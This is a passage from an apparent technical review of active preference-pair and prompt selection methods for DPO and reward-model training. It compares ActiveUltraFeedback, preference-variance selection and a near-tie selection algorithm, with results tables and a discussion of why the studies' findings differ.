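A rule that favours large gaps can work well when the candidates differ more. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of heads estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. The language model Qwen 3 235B then judged the chosen pair by rating both responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

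Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for choosing which pair of responses to compare. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a reward for every response from within its range of uncertainty and picks the response with the highest draw, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward, measured from the top of the first response's range to the bottom of the second's. Both rules build on the delta learning hypothesis that the difference in quality between two training responses matters more than how good either of them is.

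The researchers tested the rules by training a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each resulting dataset of about 60,000 pairs. The table gives the judge's average ratings and the improvement over the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. The policy figure is an average over four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended answers.

| Selection rule | Rating of preferred response | Rating of rejected response | Policy gain (points) | Reward model gain (points) |
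|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.8 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 | 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Infomax mostly chose responses from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict. These responses were useful for training a reward model, but the policy learned to imitate mediocre preferred responses. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses and paired them with others that were nearly as good. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one, so the policy had little to learn from pairs this close in quality.

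DeltaQwen, an earlier method, uses no labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Its policy did best on average, though its reward model was by far the worst in the table. Since the pairs had no labels, the policy's gain can't have come from learning anyone's answers. Evidently, a pair can be a good training example for DPO even when its label has no value of information, because the policy learns to imitate one response and avoid the other.

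The two new rules produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection, infomax or double Thompson sampling did with 60,000. The claim that one-sixth of the data can be enough comes from this result. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the baseline. The rules reduce only the number of labels needed, because the system still generates 30 responses to every prompt.

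The advantage for policies seems solid. In a separate test with five random seeds, double reversed Thompson sampling improved policies by 11.4 points and DeltaUCB by 10.1, more than twice the gain from random pairs. The advantage for reward models is doubtful, because in the same test the two methods improved them by 27.7 and 28.2 points, about as much as random pairs did in the main experiment. About half of the policy gain from double reversed Thompson sampling came from AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark of open-ended answers.

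The ranking also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, the new rules remained among the best. Random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better than with DPO, although they needed large datasets. DeltaQwen's performance dropped sharply, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to its always comparing the same two models.

### Choosing prompts as well as responses

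Researchers can use a similar idea to choose which prompts to label. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes five responses to each prompt. A single reward model predicts the preference between the responses in every pair, and the preference variance is the variance of these predictions. It is low for the question "Are you an AI assistant?", which leads to similar responses, but may be high for a question about how to hack a computer, where responses can range from instructions to a refusal.

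Preference variance measures how much one reward model's predictions differ between pairs, so it can be high even when the reward is known exactly. Despite its name, it has little in common with infomax, which measures how much several reward models disagree about one pair.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. A prompt with almost no variance therefore can't change the policy much, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a high-variance prompt will change it for the better.

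Selection by preference variance helped modestly. On the instruction-following dataset UltraFeedback, training on the 10 percent of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 32.5 percent for training on all the prompts. Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, while Melikidze and colleagues describe the dataset as synthetic, with a model as the judge.

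Choosing prompts by preference variance also worked better than choosing them by the largest gap in reward between any two responses. A single extreme response can create a large gap, whereas preference variance depends on all the pairs. And once a difference in reward makes the answer almost certain, increasing it further hardly changes the predicted probability.

### Near-ties whose order is uncertain

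The method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* favours almost the opposite kind of pair. Its aim is a reward model that predicts the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed pool. For each pair, the algorithm estimates the difference in reward and a margin of error D, then asks about the pair with the highest:

D − |estimated difference|

Suppose the estimated difference between the two responses is 3 in one pair, with a margin of error of 2, and 0.2 in another, with a margin of 0.5. Rules that only reduce uncertainty would select the first pair because its estimate is less precise. But even the low end of that estimate is 1, so the first response is almost certainly better. In the second pair, either response could be better. Subtracting each estimate from its margin gives scores of −1 and 0.3, so the algorithm selects the second pair.

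A more elaborate version of the algorithm comes with a guarantee. With a probability the designer chooses, it ranks every pair in the pool correctly, and the number of labels it needs depends mainly on:

ρ = min max V(z, λ) / Δ(z)²

The minimum is over λ, the share of labels that each pair receives, and the maximum is over pairs z. Δ(z) is the true difference in reward, and V(z, λ) measures how imprecise the estimate of that difference is under the allocation λ. Halving the smallest difference can quadruple the number of labels needed, but large differences are easy to settle, and the algorithm stops using labels on them.

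The paper gives an example with d pairs that carry no information about one another. One pair has a small difference ε, and the rest have a difference of 1. Spreading the labels almost evenly takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while the simple rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

No method with the same reliability can improve on this main term by more than a constant factor, which depends on the largest true difference in reward. The factor is about 19 for a difference of 5 units and about 2,750 for 10 units. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that people answer according to a known formula such as Bradley-Terry. At the end, the algorithm has to ask people to repeat all the comparisons from its main phase, because the proof requires labels that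 didn't influence which comparisons it chose. The simple rule doesn't need this second round, but it has no general guarantee.

Tests of the simple rule used recorded human labels from a dataset of helpful and harmless responses, with a linear reward model on top of a frozen Gemma model. Over 50 random splits of the data, the reward model consistently made more accurate predictions with comparisons selected by this rule than with those selected at random or by four other rules. A common design rule that uses only the information in the features did well early but then improved slowly. Choosing the pair closest to a tie started slowly and caught up later.

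In another test, the reward models chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The results favoured the new rule over all five alternatives, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. The improvement over the design rule was among the smaller ones.

Ranking every pair correctly is still only a proxy for a good policy. A near-tie takes the most labels to settle, yet misranking it lowers the reward least. The algorithm could also use labels to rank two bad responses, as infomax did with C and D. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* defends the objective by arguing that a reward model should do more than pick a winner, but it does not establish how much the extra accuracy improves the language model.

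### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Baseline | What the score favours | Source of labels | What the labels train | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Random pairs from a fixed language model | Responses that may be best, or ensemble variance | Simulator | Reward model | Best of 100 responses | About a tenth of the labels with double Thompson sampling |
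| Asghari and colleagues | Offline training, also online training with random pairs | Ensemble variance | Simulator | Reward model and policy | Win rate with the same simulator | Under a tenth of the labels compared with offline training |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Random pairs from the current policy | Response entropy, then reward margin | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Policy, by DPO | Win rate and benchmarks | No consistent gain |
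| Melikidze and colleagues | Random pairs from 30 models, among others | Large predicted gap | Large language model | Policy, by DPO, and a separate reward model | Benchmarks | As little as a sixth of the data for policies |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Random pairs from a fixed pool and four other rules | Near-ties of uncertain order | Recorded human labels | Reward model | Accuracy and best of eight responses | More accurate, with modest gains in the responses chosen |

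How the label is used explains much of the conflict between near-ties and large gaps. A reward model learns most from answers it can't predict, while DPO needs examples with a clear difference in quality. When DPO trains on the queried pair, one pair has to serve both purposes. Asghari and colleagues' system largely avoids this conflict by asking about the pair on which the ensemble disagrees most, then training the policy mainly on pairs with a large gap in predicted reward. This may be why infomax worked in their system and failed with DPO.

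How well a selection rule works also depends on the candidate responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* and *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested rules that favour a large difference in reward, with opposite results. In the first study, one small model wrote all the responses, and the change in its own probabilities was used to estimate their quality. In the second, models of very different ability wrote the responses, and an ensemble trained on the judge's labels estimated their quality. Large real differences in quality were therefore common in the second study, and the rule had a better chance of finding them.

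The size of a saving depends on the baseline. Offline training is a weak baseline for a system that also updates its policy after every 64 labels, so a tenfold saving over it is little evidence about the effect of selection alone. The tenfold saving from double Thompson sampling comes from a cleaner comparison, because only the choice of pair and the reward model's design differed, but the language model in that comparison was never trained on the results.

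These experiments differ most from ordinary use in where their labels come from. Simulators don't disagree with one another as people do, and selection can bring out a model judge's biases. Gleave and Irving's negative result came from recorded human labels, but their rules chose among existing comparisons, not new responses to a prompt. The only study in the table with human labels scored comparisons with a linear model and did not train a language model on the result.
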